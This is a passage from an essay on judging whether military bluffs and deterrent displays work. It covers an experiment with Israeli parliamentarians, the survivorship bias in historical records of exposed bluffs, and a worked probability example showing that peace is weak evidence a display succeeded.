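Experimenters can control what an audience sees, which historians can't do with a case like Khrushchev's speeches in 1961. In 2018 the political scientists Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon published an experiment in which current and former members of the Israeli parliament read about an invented crisis and judged how likely a foreign leader was to stand firm. Moving military forces and making public threats both made the leader seem more determined. The size of the effect depended more on the politicians' general outlook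 on foreign policy than on their military or political experience.

This fits the dispute over Soviet missiles, in which officials read the same reports but estimated different totals. The evidence is indirect, however, because the experiment measured beliefs about a leader's willingness to fight rather than about whether a weapon exists, and a wrong answer put no participant's country at risk.

The historical cases are also a biased sample, because historians only know about bluffs that were exposed, and failed bluffs are more likely to be exposed. If 60 of 100 bluffs worked, and opponents exposed 30 of the 40 failures at the time while archives later revealed six of the successes, historians would know of 36 bluffs. They would calculate a success rate of 17%, when the true rate was 60%. The Soviet bomber and missile bluffs are famous partly because the United States exposed them with photographs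 and later declassified the files. A successful bluff from 1975 would still be missing from the record if the state that made it had kept its archives closed.

Peace is also weak evidence that a display worked. Suppose that an attack would have had a 5% chance of happening without a display, and that the display either prevented it completely or made no difference. Peace was then certain if the display worked and 95% likely if it didn't. An observer who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing no attack, move from 50% to about 51% confidence that the display worked. Iran's restraint towards Iraq and America's towards the Soviet Union are similarly weak evidence that those displays worked.

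The people who stage displays have the opposite bias. They like to think their work mattered, and they can take credit for an opponent's later troubles. The unnamed officials spoke in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed, when it was tempting to believe that a trick in a missile test had helped bring it down.
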